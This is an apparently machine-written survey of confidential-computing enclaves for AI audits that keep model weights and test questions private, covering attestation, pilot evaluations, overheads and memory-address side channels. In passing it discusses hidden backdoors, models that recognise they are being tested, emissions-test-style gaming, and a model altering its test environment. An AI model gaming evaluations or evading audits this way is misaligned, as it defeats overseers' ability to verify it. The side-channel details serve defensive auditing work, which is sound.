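# Oblivious computation in hardware enclaves for auditing AI models without exposing their weights

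## Why auditors want access to weights, and what an enclave offers

An AI audit is a test of an AI model by someone other than the company that built it. Government safety institutes and non-profit evaluators run these tests, mostly on large language models and often shortly before a release. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so developers guard them closely. Auditors also want to keep their test questions secret, because the questions lose much of their value once the developer has seen them.

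A hardware enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. If the developer loads the weights into an enclave and the auditor loads the questions, the test can run without either side seeing the other's material. However, the operator may still see which memory addresses a program touches, and those addresses can depend on the secrets. Oblivious computation remedies this by making the program's access pattern (the sequence of addresses it touches) depend only on public facts, such as the length of the input.

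### What each side keeps from the other

Google DeepMind (2026) described the older practice in high-stakes evaluations as a trade-off in which either the evaluator handed over the test prompts or the developer handed over the weights. Usually the evaluator has handed over the prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, knew of no outside evaluator who had received a leading model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark. Tests run through the developer's interface, where the developer can read every question. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain data, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. Because the developer could see the questions, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set.

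*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which the developer withholds something the auditor needs and the auditor also withholds something the developer needs. The conflict over test questions is less direct than the one over weights. The developer does not need the questions themselves, but it wants assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed bounds and handling sensitive access securely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the auditor work, which exposes the questions.

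Developers most want to protect the weights, because they cost tens of millions of dollars to train and anyone who stole them could misuse the model. The architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers) is also commercially sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including architectural ones, halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned the design would save a substantial amount of money. They also list as sensitive the procedures for sampling answers and the details of safety measures, since those details could help an attacker bypass the measures. Trask and colleagues include inference code, the program that runs inputs through the weights, among the sensitive items.

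Auditors have their own reasons for keeping their questions private. Questions that end up in training data inflate later scores, because the model may have memorised the answers. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. The study used public benchmarks, so it shows that contamination is common but not that developers collect private audit questions. Some questions, for instance in a test of cyberattack skills, are dangerous in themselves. Auditors also have reason to hide their methods, because a developer who knew exactly how an auditor scored a model could raise the score without improving the property it was meant to measure. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from steering position, speed and other inputs, and adjusted the emission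 controls accordingly.

An auditor who keeps its methods secret from the developer loses some of the developer's help. After the outside evaluator now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving the auditor deeper access would bring many of the same benefits without reducing its independence. That seems right for methods a competent auditor could develop alone, but less clearly right where the developer's knowledge of its own model is hard to replace.

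### What deeper access lets an auditor find

The usual terms for describing access come from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which distinguished three depths of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three depths and details what each includes.

With black-box access, the auditor can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or the activations (intermediate values) inside some layers. It can also include fine-tuning (further training) on the auditor's own data. With white-box access, the auditor can see all the activations and fine-tune the model towards an objective they choose. They can also compute gradients,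 which show how a small change in any internal value would change the output. Charnock and colleagues match these three levels of access to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

With access to the weights, an auditor can read off the probability of a harmful answer instead of asking the same question hundreds of times to estimate it. There are also questions that a model's answers alone cannot settle. The clearest is whether the model contains a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

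Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a string of five tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10²⁵ such strings. An auditor who tried a billion of them every second would need some 300 million years to try them all, and every answer would look normal until the right string came up. Real auditors use better search methods, but according to Charnock and colleagues, who cite Casper's paper, black-box methods have still proved unreliable for detecting backdoors. An auditor with access to the model's internals can use gradients to guide the search for troublesome inputs, look for telltale patterns in the activations, or fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour. These methods may still miss a backdoor, but each gives the auditor evidence that normal-looking answers do not. Good test results are also open to doubt when a model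 can tell that it is being tested. The evaluator Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed in 2025.

Deeper access carries more risk for the developer. Charnock and colleagues list research in which outsiders used probabilities or gradients to recover a model's hidden dimensions, some of its layers and, in extreme cases, weights. They consider these risks manageable because an auditor can have white-box access without holding the weights file. The developer can compute the activations on its own servers and send them to the auditor through an interface. Bucknall and colleagues object that every such arrangement lets the developer see the test. An enclave could, in principle, solve both problems. The auditor's program would examine the activations inside the enclave, and only a result agreed in advance would come out.

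### How an enclave works

The operator of a rented computer could read the renter's data, or could secretly run a different program and return false results. Trask and colleagues call these problems privacy and veracity. An enclave addresses privacy with isolation and encryption, and veracity with measurement and attestation.

Isolation means that the processor blocks the host from accessing the enclave's memory. The host is the party that operates the machine and its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor can read everything its virtual machines hold. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave, which would let an outsider pause and inspect a program. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, distinguish enclaves by how much they protect. Intel's SGX protects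 selected parts of a single application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. A confidential virtual machine can run ordinary software with little change, but it has a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the enclave's security guarantees to hold.

Memory encryption protects data on its way to the memory chips, which sit outside the processor. The processor generates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. A circuit in the memory controller encrypts data leaving the processor and decrypts data returning to it. Inside the processor the values are unencrypted, because ordinary arithmetic doesn't work on encrypted values. The hypervisor still manages memory and devices but sees only ciphertext. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving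 Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that access patterns remain visible, which is the most important limitation for oblivious computation.

Measurement establishes which software the enclave has loaded. The first layer computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes, and then passes control to it. Each layer does the same for the next, up to the application. A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, so Trask and colleagues want every layer above the chip maker's own firmware to have a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and fingerprint. Some settings and start-up options affect a program's behaviour but aren't included in its fingerprint. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits put great weight on these when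 auditing WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service.

Attestation lets people elsewhere check the fingerprints. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which software an enclave has loaded, using a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model (2026)* describes three checks that the recipient makes. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement (the software's fingerprint) must match the one the recipient expects, and the statement must contain a nonce, a random number the recipient has just supplied, so that a statement from an earlier, honest session can't be reused.

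Only after these checks should anyone release a secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, gives this sequence for the weights:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and leaves the key with a key management service, a program that releases keys under fixed rules.
2. The enclave starts, creates a temporary pair of keys, and sends the service an attestation that includes the public key of the pair.
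3. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can recover it, and sends it over.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The auditor can follow the same routine with the test questions. The protection depends on details such as where the key management service runs. If it runs on the cloud operator's own systems, the operator may be able to obtain the key there and decrypt the weights without accessing the enclave.

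Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A program that copied the auditor's questions to the developer would still pass attestation. Both sides therefore have to inspect the code beforehand, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that neither should accept a version compiled by the other side alone. But inspection could expose inference code and test methods that are meant to stay secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts of its code, while a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. They reason that a model's design lies in how its developer combines elementary operations, which are themselves public.

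### Adding a GPU

Large models run on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, but a confidential virtual machine by itself protects only the main processor and its memory. One option is to attach an ordinary GPU to the enclave and have the processor block all other access to it. Data then crosses the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". The alternative is a GPU with its own protected mode. NVIDIA released the first commercial GPUs of this kind in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept the mode in the later Blackwell generation.

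NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest on an H100 by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The GPU can provide protection only together with a confidential virtual machine. When it starts in protected mode, it loads only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature and raises a firewall that blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the entire register space from outside, 99.78% of the fields returned zero in protected mode. Another 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, still returned values, and their functions are largely undocumented.

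Next, the GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, establishes a shared secret with the GPU and derives separate keys from it for the different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine then requests an attestation from the GPU and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. Programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). To transfer data between the virtual machine and the GPU, the sender encrypts it and places it in ordinary shared memory called the bounce buffer. The receiver copies the data from there and decrypts it. The host can read the bounce buffer, but it contains only ciphertext.

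Accounts differ on whether data is encrypted in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plain form there while the GPU works, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the data as encrypted. That study, by the company Confidential.ai, measured speed and took the security guarantees as given, so Gu and colleagues are the better guide, at least for the H100. By their account, the firewall protects the data from the host's software, and the memory is sealed in the same package as the chip, which makes it difficult for someone with tools to probe.

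When a model is too large for one GPU, its activations must travel between GPUs. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted, whereas Blackwell encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same Blackwell machine with and without the protection, and found that it reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% in well-configured systems and by 30 to 40% in poorly configured ones.

### Who is watching

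In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino (2025) assume realistic constraints: developers do not share weights, auditors show their code and data only to regulators, and the machines belong to a third party that nobody trusts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further by having each party treat all the others as potential attackers. Under that assumption, an audit has four observers.

| Observer | What the observer sees in the normal course | What the observer must not learn |
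|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The agreed result and the visible parts of the code | Weights, architecture, hidden inference code |
| Developer | The visible parts of the code, and the result if the agreement allows | Test questions, hidden test methods, the model's answers to the questions |
| Host | Encrypted memory and traffic, timing, and possibly memory addresses | The secrets of both sides |
| Person with physical access | All that the host sees, plus electrical signals between the chips | The secrets of both sides |

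The model's answers belong in the developer's row because a question can often be inferred from its answer. One party may also hold two of these positions. In the 2026 pilot by Trask and colleagues, Google supplied the model and also owned the cloud it ran on, so the auditor needed protection from a developer that could do anything the host could.

The physical observer is the most disputed of the four. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's protected mode covers basic physical attacks, including devices that record traffic on a connection, but not sophisticated ones. Gloria Z thinks a government that controls its own data centre could extract keys with such recording devices comparatively easily. Locked cages and cameras may be enough for a commercial audit, but they don't protect against an adversary who owns the building.

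The chip manufacturer does not appear in the table, because an enclave gives no protection against it. The lowest layers of firmware are closed, and anyone who held the manufacturer's certification keys could vouch for a fake enclave. Trask and colleagues conclude that the cloud operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the system. That holds if the hardware works exactly as designed, but a design flaw could let the operator defeat the system alone.

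### The claim and its five premises

The strongest possible claim for this technology is that an audit in an enclave running oblivious code reveals nothing but its agreed result. Five things must be true for that claim to hold and be useful to a developer.

- Premise 1: The hardware is genuine and runs only code that both sides have accepted.
- Premise 2: The host cannot read the contents of memory.
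- Premise 3: The addresses that the program touches do not depend on secrets.
- Premise 4: No other observable signal carries secrets.
- Premise 5: The released result says little about the weights.

Attestation concerns the first premise and encryption the second. Vendors' descriptions of enclaves mostly cover these two features, but neither establishes the third premise. A program that looks up a word in a table reads from the address where that word's entry is stored, and encrypting the entry doesn't hide the address. Programmers have to build obliviousness into the program itself. Forough and colleagues list resistance to side channels (observable by-products of a computation, such as addresses, timing or power use) as a separate security goal from the confidentiality of inputs and of the model.

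The fourth premise is the broadest, since it covers every measurable signal other than addresses. NVIDIA's protected mode disables the GPU's performance counters, and Asad and Grunseid found that it also restricts fine-grained timers, so much that some ordinary timing functions returned negative values. These measures address signals that engineers have already identified, but fully establishing the premise would require showing that no others exist.

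The fifth premise differs from the first four because the developer could still lose even if those four held. Trask and colleagues explain enclaves with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. An enclave can compare the two figures and release only the answer. But if one millionaire may repeat the comparison with a different figure each time, thirty rounds are enough to find the other's balance to the dollar, provided it is below a billion. Each round reveals only the agreed result, but each answer halves the remaining range. In an audit, the amount revealed similarly depends on how much information each result contains and how many results the auditor may collect. A single pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about the weights, while a table of activations from a white-box test can carry far more.

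## Audits that have been run inside enclaves

Researchers described enclave audits on paper before two organisations tried one together. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed running private benchmarks with the model and the test inside an enclave, so that the benchmark's owner would see neither the weights nor the architecture. Early enclaves had too little memory for this, but the paper treated the problem as solved by GPU enclaves. Several groups have since built such systems. Most used models and questions that were already public, so their trials show whether the method works and what resources it needs, but provide little evidence of whether organisations will trust it with real secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still notes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

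### Rehearsals with public models

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with the developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used a public model and public test data, so neither side put a secret at risk. It used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

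Each organisation ran a server with OpenMined's PySyft, a program that holds private material and lets outsiders propose computations on it. The server held the supposedly secret item and a mock version, an invented substitute in the same format. A researcher at either organisation could write test code against the mock versions and submit it with rules on which inputs it could use, how it could run and who would receive the output. The servers sent the real items to an enclave only after both organisations had read and signed the code. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

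The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Drafting and approving the code took about 96% of that time, and moving the data, running the test and returning the result took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation. It also describes the dataset as private to the institute and the weights as private to Anthropic, which was the aim of the design but not the case in the trial.

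Half an hour is short, but the participants were approving a test of GPT-2, whose design was already public. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which the developer of a commercial model would want to hide. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also planned to judge the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to clear the pilot internally, but they published no figure.

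Unlike the 2024 trial, the Attestable Audits prototype, which Schnabl and colleagues built at the University of Cambridge, gives users a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one that was audited. Its enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the weights, test code and dataset to an overall score, and publishes the statement in a public log. If the developer later serves the model to customers from another enclave, that enclave checks the weights against the logged fingerprint. Without some such check, a developer could sell a different model from the one it submitted for audit.

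Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a public model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The prototype had no GPU and limited memory, so they compressed the model by storing each weight in four bits. The compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, while the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU got 58.9%. The compressed model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time, close to the uncompressed model's 2.6%.

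The protocol lets a developer compress the model inside an enclave, which certifies that the small model came from the large one. An audit of the small model then counts as a valid approximation of an audit of the large one. This seems too lenient for tests of dangerous capabilities. The auditor needs to know what the full model can do, and a compressed model that scores seven points lower on general knowledge may fail where the full model would succeed.

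### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU, but that figure leaves out the added cost of the enclave. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The published ratio is $2.61 to $0.12. With the enclave included, the ratio is about 48.

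Encryption and isolation account for very little of this extra cost. On four cores, the model produced 1.84 tokens a second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside, a slowdown of about 10%. The researchers had to rent an eight-core machine to give the enclave four cores, which roughly doubled the price. Nearly all the rest came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, which produced 202 tokens a second. They expected a version on GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

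Other groups measured far lower overheads on GPU enclaves. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype chat service on an H100, in which the enclave added just under 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model given inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Asad and Grunseid give a similar figure of 1 to 3% for well-configured Blackwell systems. The reports on the 2024 trial and on Google's Gemini evaluation both give an overhead of less than 5%, but neither group measured it. The Gemini paper cites a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the chips. The independent results make the under-5% figure believable for ordinary queries to a model that fits the hardware well.

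Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has been working on secure ways to give auditors access to a model's internals since at least 2025, when *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examined how to run such audits. In 2026 it tested GLM-5.1, an openly published model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs provided by Tinfoil, a company that rents out enclaves. Tinfoil reported the results itself in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Pour Demain's design would let an auditor record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised parts handle each token.

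In normal operation the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7%, within the 5 to 7% range that McCann-Sayles and Verma consider typical. When Pour Demain attached vllm-lens, the UK institute's open-source tool for reading activations, the enclave slowed the model by 33.4%.

The difference comes from how the processor directs the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. To avoid sending each instruction separately, the serving software normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The tool for reading activations runs small pieces of Python code on the processor after each layer, but replaying the recording skips them, so the auditor has to turn the recording off. The processor and GPU then exchange many more messages, and in an enclave the delay arises in the encrypted link between them.

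McCann-Sayles and Verma also published timings that separate these effects. The percentages differ from those for GLM-5.1, so the timings seem to come from a run with a different model, which the post does not name.

| Configuration | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate instructions, no tool attached | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
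| Separate instructions, tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Almost all of the extra enclave overhead comes from turning off the recording, since attaching the tool raises the overhead only from 33% to 38%. But these percentages understate the total slowdown. Reading activations made the model about three and a half times slower even without an enclave, and with the enclave the run took nearly five times as long as ordinary use without one. Tinfoil has an interest in reporting low enclave overhead, though these figures are hardly favorable to its product. The company suggests turning off the recording only for the layers under study, which nobody had yet tried in this setting.

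The rest of the audit system is less mature than the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which describes a design much like Pour Demain's, rates the enclave layer as ready for production, but the part that would pass internal signals to the auditor still needs to be implemented and tested.

### The Gemini evaluation

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google has not released. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the weights and the model's owner never sees the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The 2024 trial had used the same approach but protected nobody's actual secrets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind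 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

Two evaluators tested the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hate speech, self-harm, and attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

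The enclave was a confidential virtual machine on Google's cloud, protected by Intel's TDX and equipped with one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Google's serving software ran the model inside the enclave, and the other programs there communicated with that software through a connection that exists only within a single machine. MLCommons had already used this cloud service to test encrypted medical imaging models.

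Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives that party one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation.
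4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test for the other to develop against.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, blacking out parts of the code if it wishes.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, with proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side they have agreed on, or to both.

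The private material reaches the enclave before both sides have approved the code, whereas in the 2024 trial it moved there only after they had. In the meantime, its safety depends on PySyft refusing to run any code that lacks both approvals.

The pilot also seems to have released more than a score from the enclave. In the general design, the evaluator receives only aggregate measurements, but in the pilot AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff judged them. The pilot therefore did not test the narrower guarantee that only a summary leaves the enclave. AVERI saw no more than an ordinary user of the model sees, though, and human judgement may have been the best way to assess harmful content.

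Trask and colleagues do not report scores, the number of prompts or the running time. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model behaved in the enclave as it does for ordinary customers, or how long a larger test would take. Repeating the prompts through Google's normal interface would have checked the first point, but it would have shown Google the questions. The pilot does show that a major developer, a non-profit and a government institute were willing to run an audit this way with material they wanted to protect.

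### Approving code that one side cannot read

Premise 1 of the strong claim for enclave audits is that the hardware is genuine and runs only code both sides have accepted. In the 2024 trial, both organisations could read all of the code. When each side keeps part of its code secret, both have to approve a program they can only partly read.

Trask and colleagues deal with this through the approved lists of functions mentioned earlier. For example, the hidden part of a developer's code might multiply an input by a matrix, add another set of numbers and pass the result through a standard formula. The order and size of these operations stay hidden, but each operation is a public function in JAX or PyTorch, the open-source libraries that most developers use to build neural networks. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines against the list, which can include a function that adds two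 arrays but not one that starts a network server or writes data where it would leave the enclave. The evaluator therefore knows, without reading the hidden lines, that they contain no instruction for sending its questions out.

The evaluator's hidden code has to satisfy a similar list, which also excludes functions that could leak the developer's secrets. Both checks restrict which functions the code calls, but not the information in an output that the two sides have already permitted. If hidden scoring code returns a single number, the developer can be confident that nothing else leaves the enclave, but still doesn't know how the code computed that number.

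Google could not meet the requirement in the pilot because it would have had to run Gemini using only components from open-source libraries, and the team judged that replacing the proprietary ones was too much engineering work for the project. As a result, some of the code was neither open to inspection nor restricted to approved functions. Trask and colleagues state that AVERI knew this and accepted the overall setup.

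The paper discloses two further gaps. The enclave's operating system is open source, and Google publishes its expected fingerprints, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy from the source because the build process uses private signing keys. The pilot relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation. Both fall short of the paper's standard, which calls for reproducible builds and for each participant to verify the attestation without relying on a central service.

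Both sides accepted the code, but AVERI could not check part of what it accepted, so Premise 1 held only in a weak sense. All three gaps concern the secrecy of the evaluator's questions, and they matter more because Google was also the host. Nothing suggests that Google read the questions. The arrangement also improved on testing through the developer's interface, because the questions were much less likely to end up in a training set by accident. However, the evaluator could not fully rule out deliberate deception by Google, whether through the uninspected code or a false attestation.

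The software that manages the approvals can also have flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a public database of security vulnerabilities, covers PySyft up to version 0.9.5. Those versions did not check submitted code for dangerous operations and ran approved code inside the server's own process without proper isolation, so there was no further safeguard if a reviewer overlooked a harmful line. The Gemini pilot used the later 0.10 series, which the entry does not list as affected.

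Trask and colleagues name code review and legal agreements as the main bottleneck for double-blind evaluations, ahead of the cost of computing. People in both the 2024 trial and the Gemini pilot wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which lets users rely on a secure connection without studying its certificates. But a padlock doesn't show that the website is honest, and attestation similarly doesn't show that the code in the enclave is safe. Someone still has to read the code, or confine it so tightly that reading it matters less.

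### Several distrustful parties in one enclave

An ordinary confidential virtual machine protects the programs inside it from the host but not from each other. That suits a single customer renting a cloud computer better than an audit, where the developer's and the evaluator's programs share a machine and each side may distrust the other. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, run each party's program in its own WebAssembly sandbox, inside a virtual machine that AMD's SEV-SNP protects from the host. WebAssembly was originally developed to run untrusted code safely in web browsers. A sandboxed program can use only the files, connections and other resources that the system has explicitly given it.

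Before uploading any secrets, the parties negotiate what Thijsman and colleagues call a Commitment Manifest, which lists the participants, their programs and data, the channels through which the programs may exchange information, and who may receive each output. One party sends it to a supervising program inside the virtual machine, which locks the manifest against replacement. The other parties then request an attestation that covers both the software and the locked manifest. If everything matches, they upload their programs and data. The supervisor rejects any program whose requested resources differ from those the manifest allows. Once every item has arrived, it connects the programs as agreed, runs them, and releases each output only to the party entitled to it.

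Sandboxing reduces the need to inspect the other side's code. With an approved list, a tool has to recognise every function in the hidden lines, which was the difficulty with Gemini's proprietary components. A sandbox instead blocks any program from reaching resources outside its permissions, whatever functions it contains. The parties still have to trust the sandbox and the supervisor, so they need to be able to read the code of both.

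Locking the manifest also addresses a weakness in basic attestation, which describes the virtual machine only as it was at launch, even though the machine keeps loading programs afterward. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to alter its own test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But a fingerprint taken only at launch would not reflect such a change. Thijsman and colleagues use the attested supervisor to enforce the agreed rules for as long as the machine runs.

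Their prototype is not yet ready to audit a large model. They tested it on a 16-core server, with at most 4 gigabytes of memory for each virtual machine. Running time barely increased for programs that read memory in order and about doubled for programs that jump around in it. Most of the added time came from the sandbox, and the hardware protection added little more. The prototype did not encrypt connections to the participants or verify their identities, and a real audit would need both. The manifest controls which channels exist but not what the parties send through them, a limit it shares with the approved lists.

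Existing systems need a new protocol for each combination of parties, secrets and trust assumptions. The Attestable Audits prototype, for example, uses fingerprints to link three attestations, which show in turn that a compressed model came from a certain original, earned a certain score and produced a particular answer. An outsider can follow the chain without seeing the weights. *Cove* turns attested steps like these into reusable parts that several parties can assemble into the audit they need. Its design covers confidential benchmarks, proof that a model answering users has a certain capability, and arrangements in which two parties verify each other's capabilities. The open-source version runs on Intel's TDX, and its developers have demonstrated it on a confidential benchmark.

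*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes putting an openly published language model inside the enclave to act as the auditor. Proposed uses include repeatedly checking a developer's internal practices and monitoring customers' conversations for safety, with proof that the monitor looks only for agreed kinds of misuse.

### Memory addresses in the trials

None of the papers on these trials reports running the model obliviously. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention side channels as a subject for future work, concerned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary information. Schnabl and colleagues consider an adversary that can mount side-channel attacks. Their defences are isolation and memory encryption, which hide the contents of memory but not the addresses. Thijsman and colleagues leave protection against side channels to the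 underlying hardware. The Gemini paper does not discuss access patterns or side channels.

Approved lists of functions do not fill this gap, because they are meant to stop code from sending data out. Such a list would allow code to look up a word in a table, since the lookup sends no data out, even though the memory address it reads depends on the word. The overheads of a few per cent in enclave audits so far come from attestation, isolation and encryption, and do not include the extra work of hiding which addresses the model accesses.

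## What memory addresses reveal when the contents are encrypted

Encryption hides the values stored in memory but not a program's access pattern, the sequence of addresses it reads and writes. The access pattern can reveal a secret even if the program's timing (how long it takes) and message length (how many bytes it sends and receives) are always the same.

### A table with eight entries

Suppose a program in an enclave scores an auditor's questions, which fall into eight subjects such as chemistry and cybersecurity. It keeps the scoring rules in an encrypted table with one 64-byte entry per subject. Entry 0 is at address 4,096, entry 1 is at 4,160, and entry 7, the last, is at 4,544. To score a question on subject 5, the program reads address 4,416.

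An observer who knows this layout and sees the read can subtract 4,096, divide by 64 and get 5. The observer has then learned the subject of a secret question without decrypting anything. If all eight subjects are equally likely, that is three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. A hundred unrelated lookups would reveal 300 bits.

The memory layout is rarely secret. If the enclave's software has a reproducible build, the host can make an identical copy and study how it behaves on inputs the host chooses. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu et al., 2026), a study of AMD's confidential virtual machines, assumes an attacker who has done this. Even an observer who doesn't know the layout can tell when the program returns to the same entry, and can therefore tell which questions share a subject.

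A safer program reads all eight entries every time. It multiplies the entry it needs by 1 and the others by 0, then adds up the results. The observer sees the same eight reads for every question and learns nothing about the subject from them. The program uses arithmetic instead of an "if" statement because its instructions are in memory too, so taking a different branch would also change the addresses. The program is oblivious, since its addresses depend only on the size of the table, but it does eight times as many reads. AMD (2026) gives a similar pair of programs in its side-channel guidance for programmers, one to avoid and one to write instead.

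### Why the host can see addresses

Although the host cannot read the enclave's memory, its hypervisor still assigns physical memory to each virtual machine, in blocks called pages that are usually 4,096 bytes. When a program touches a page that is not available to it, the processor pauses the program and reports the page to the host. Because the host also controls which pages are available, it can learn which ones the enclave uses and in what order.

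The enclave and the host also share the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data in lines of 64 bytes. When the enclave loads a line, it can push out the host's data, which makes the host's next access to that data slower. The host can therefore work out the enclave's addresses by timing its own accesses rather than the enclave's total running time.

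Neither kind of observation requires physical access to the machine. *TDXdown* (2024), an attack on Intel's TDX, assumed full system privileges, which an intruder could use through a remote login.

Pages give a much coarser view than cache lines, since one page contains 64 lines. How much that matters depends on how far apart the secret-dependent addresses are. The table below shows what one lookup reveals in the eight-entry example for different entry sizes, if the lookup table starts at the beginning of a page.

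| Size of each entry | Revealed by pages | Revealed by cache lines |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes | Nothing | Nothing |
| 64 bytes | Nothing | 3 bits |
| 1,024 bytes | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 4,096 bytes | 3 bits | 3 bits |

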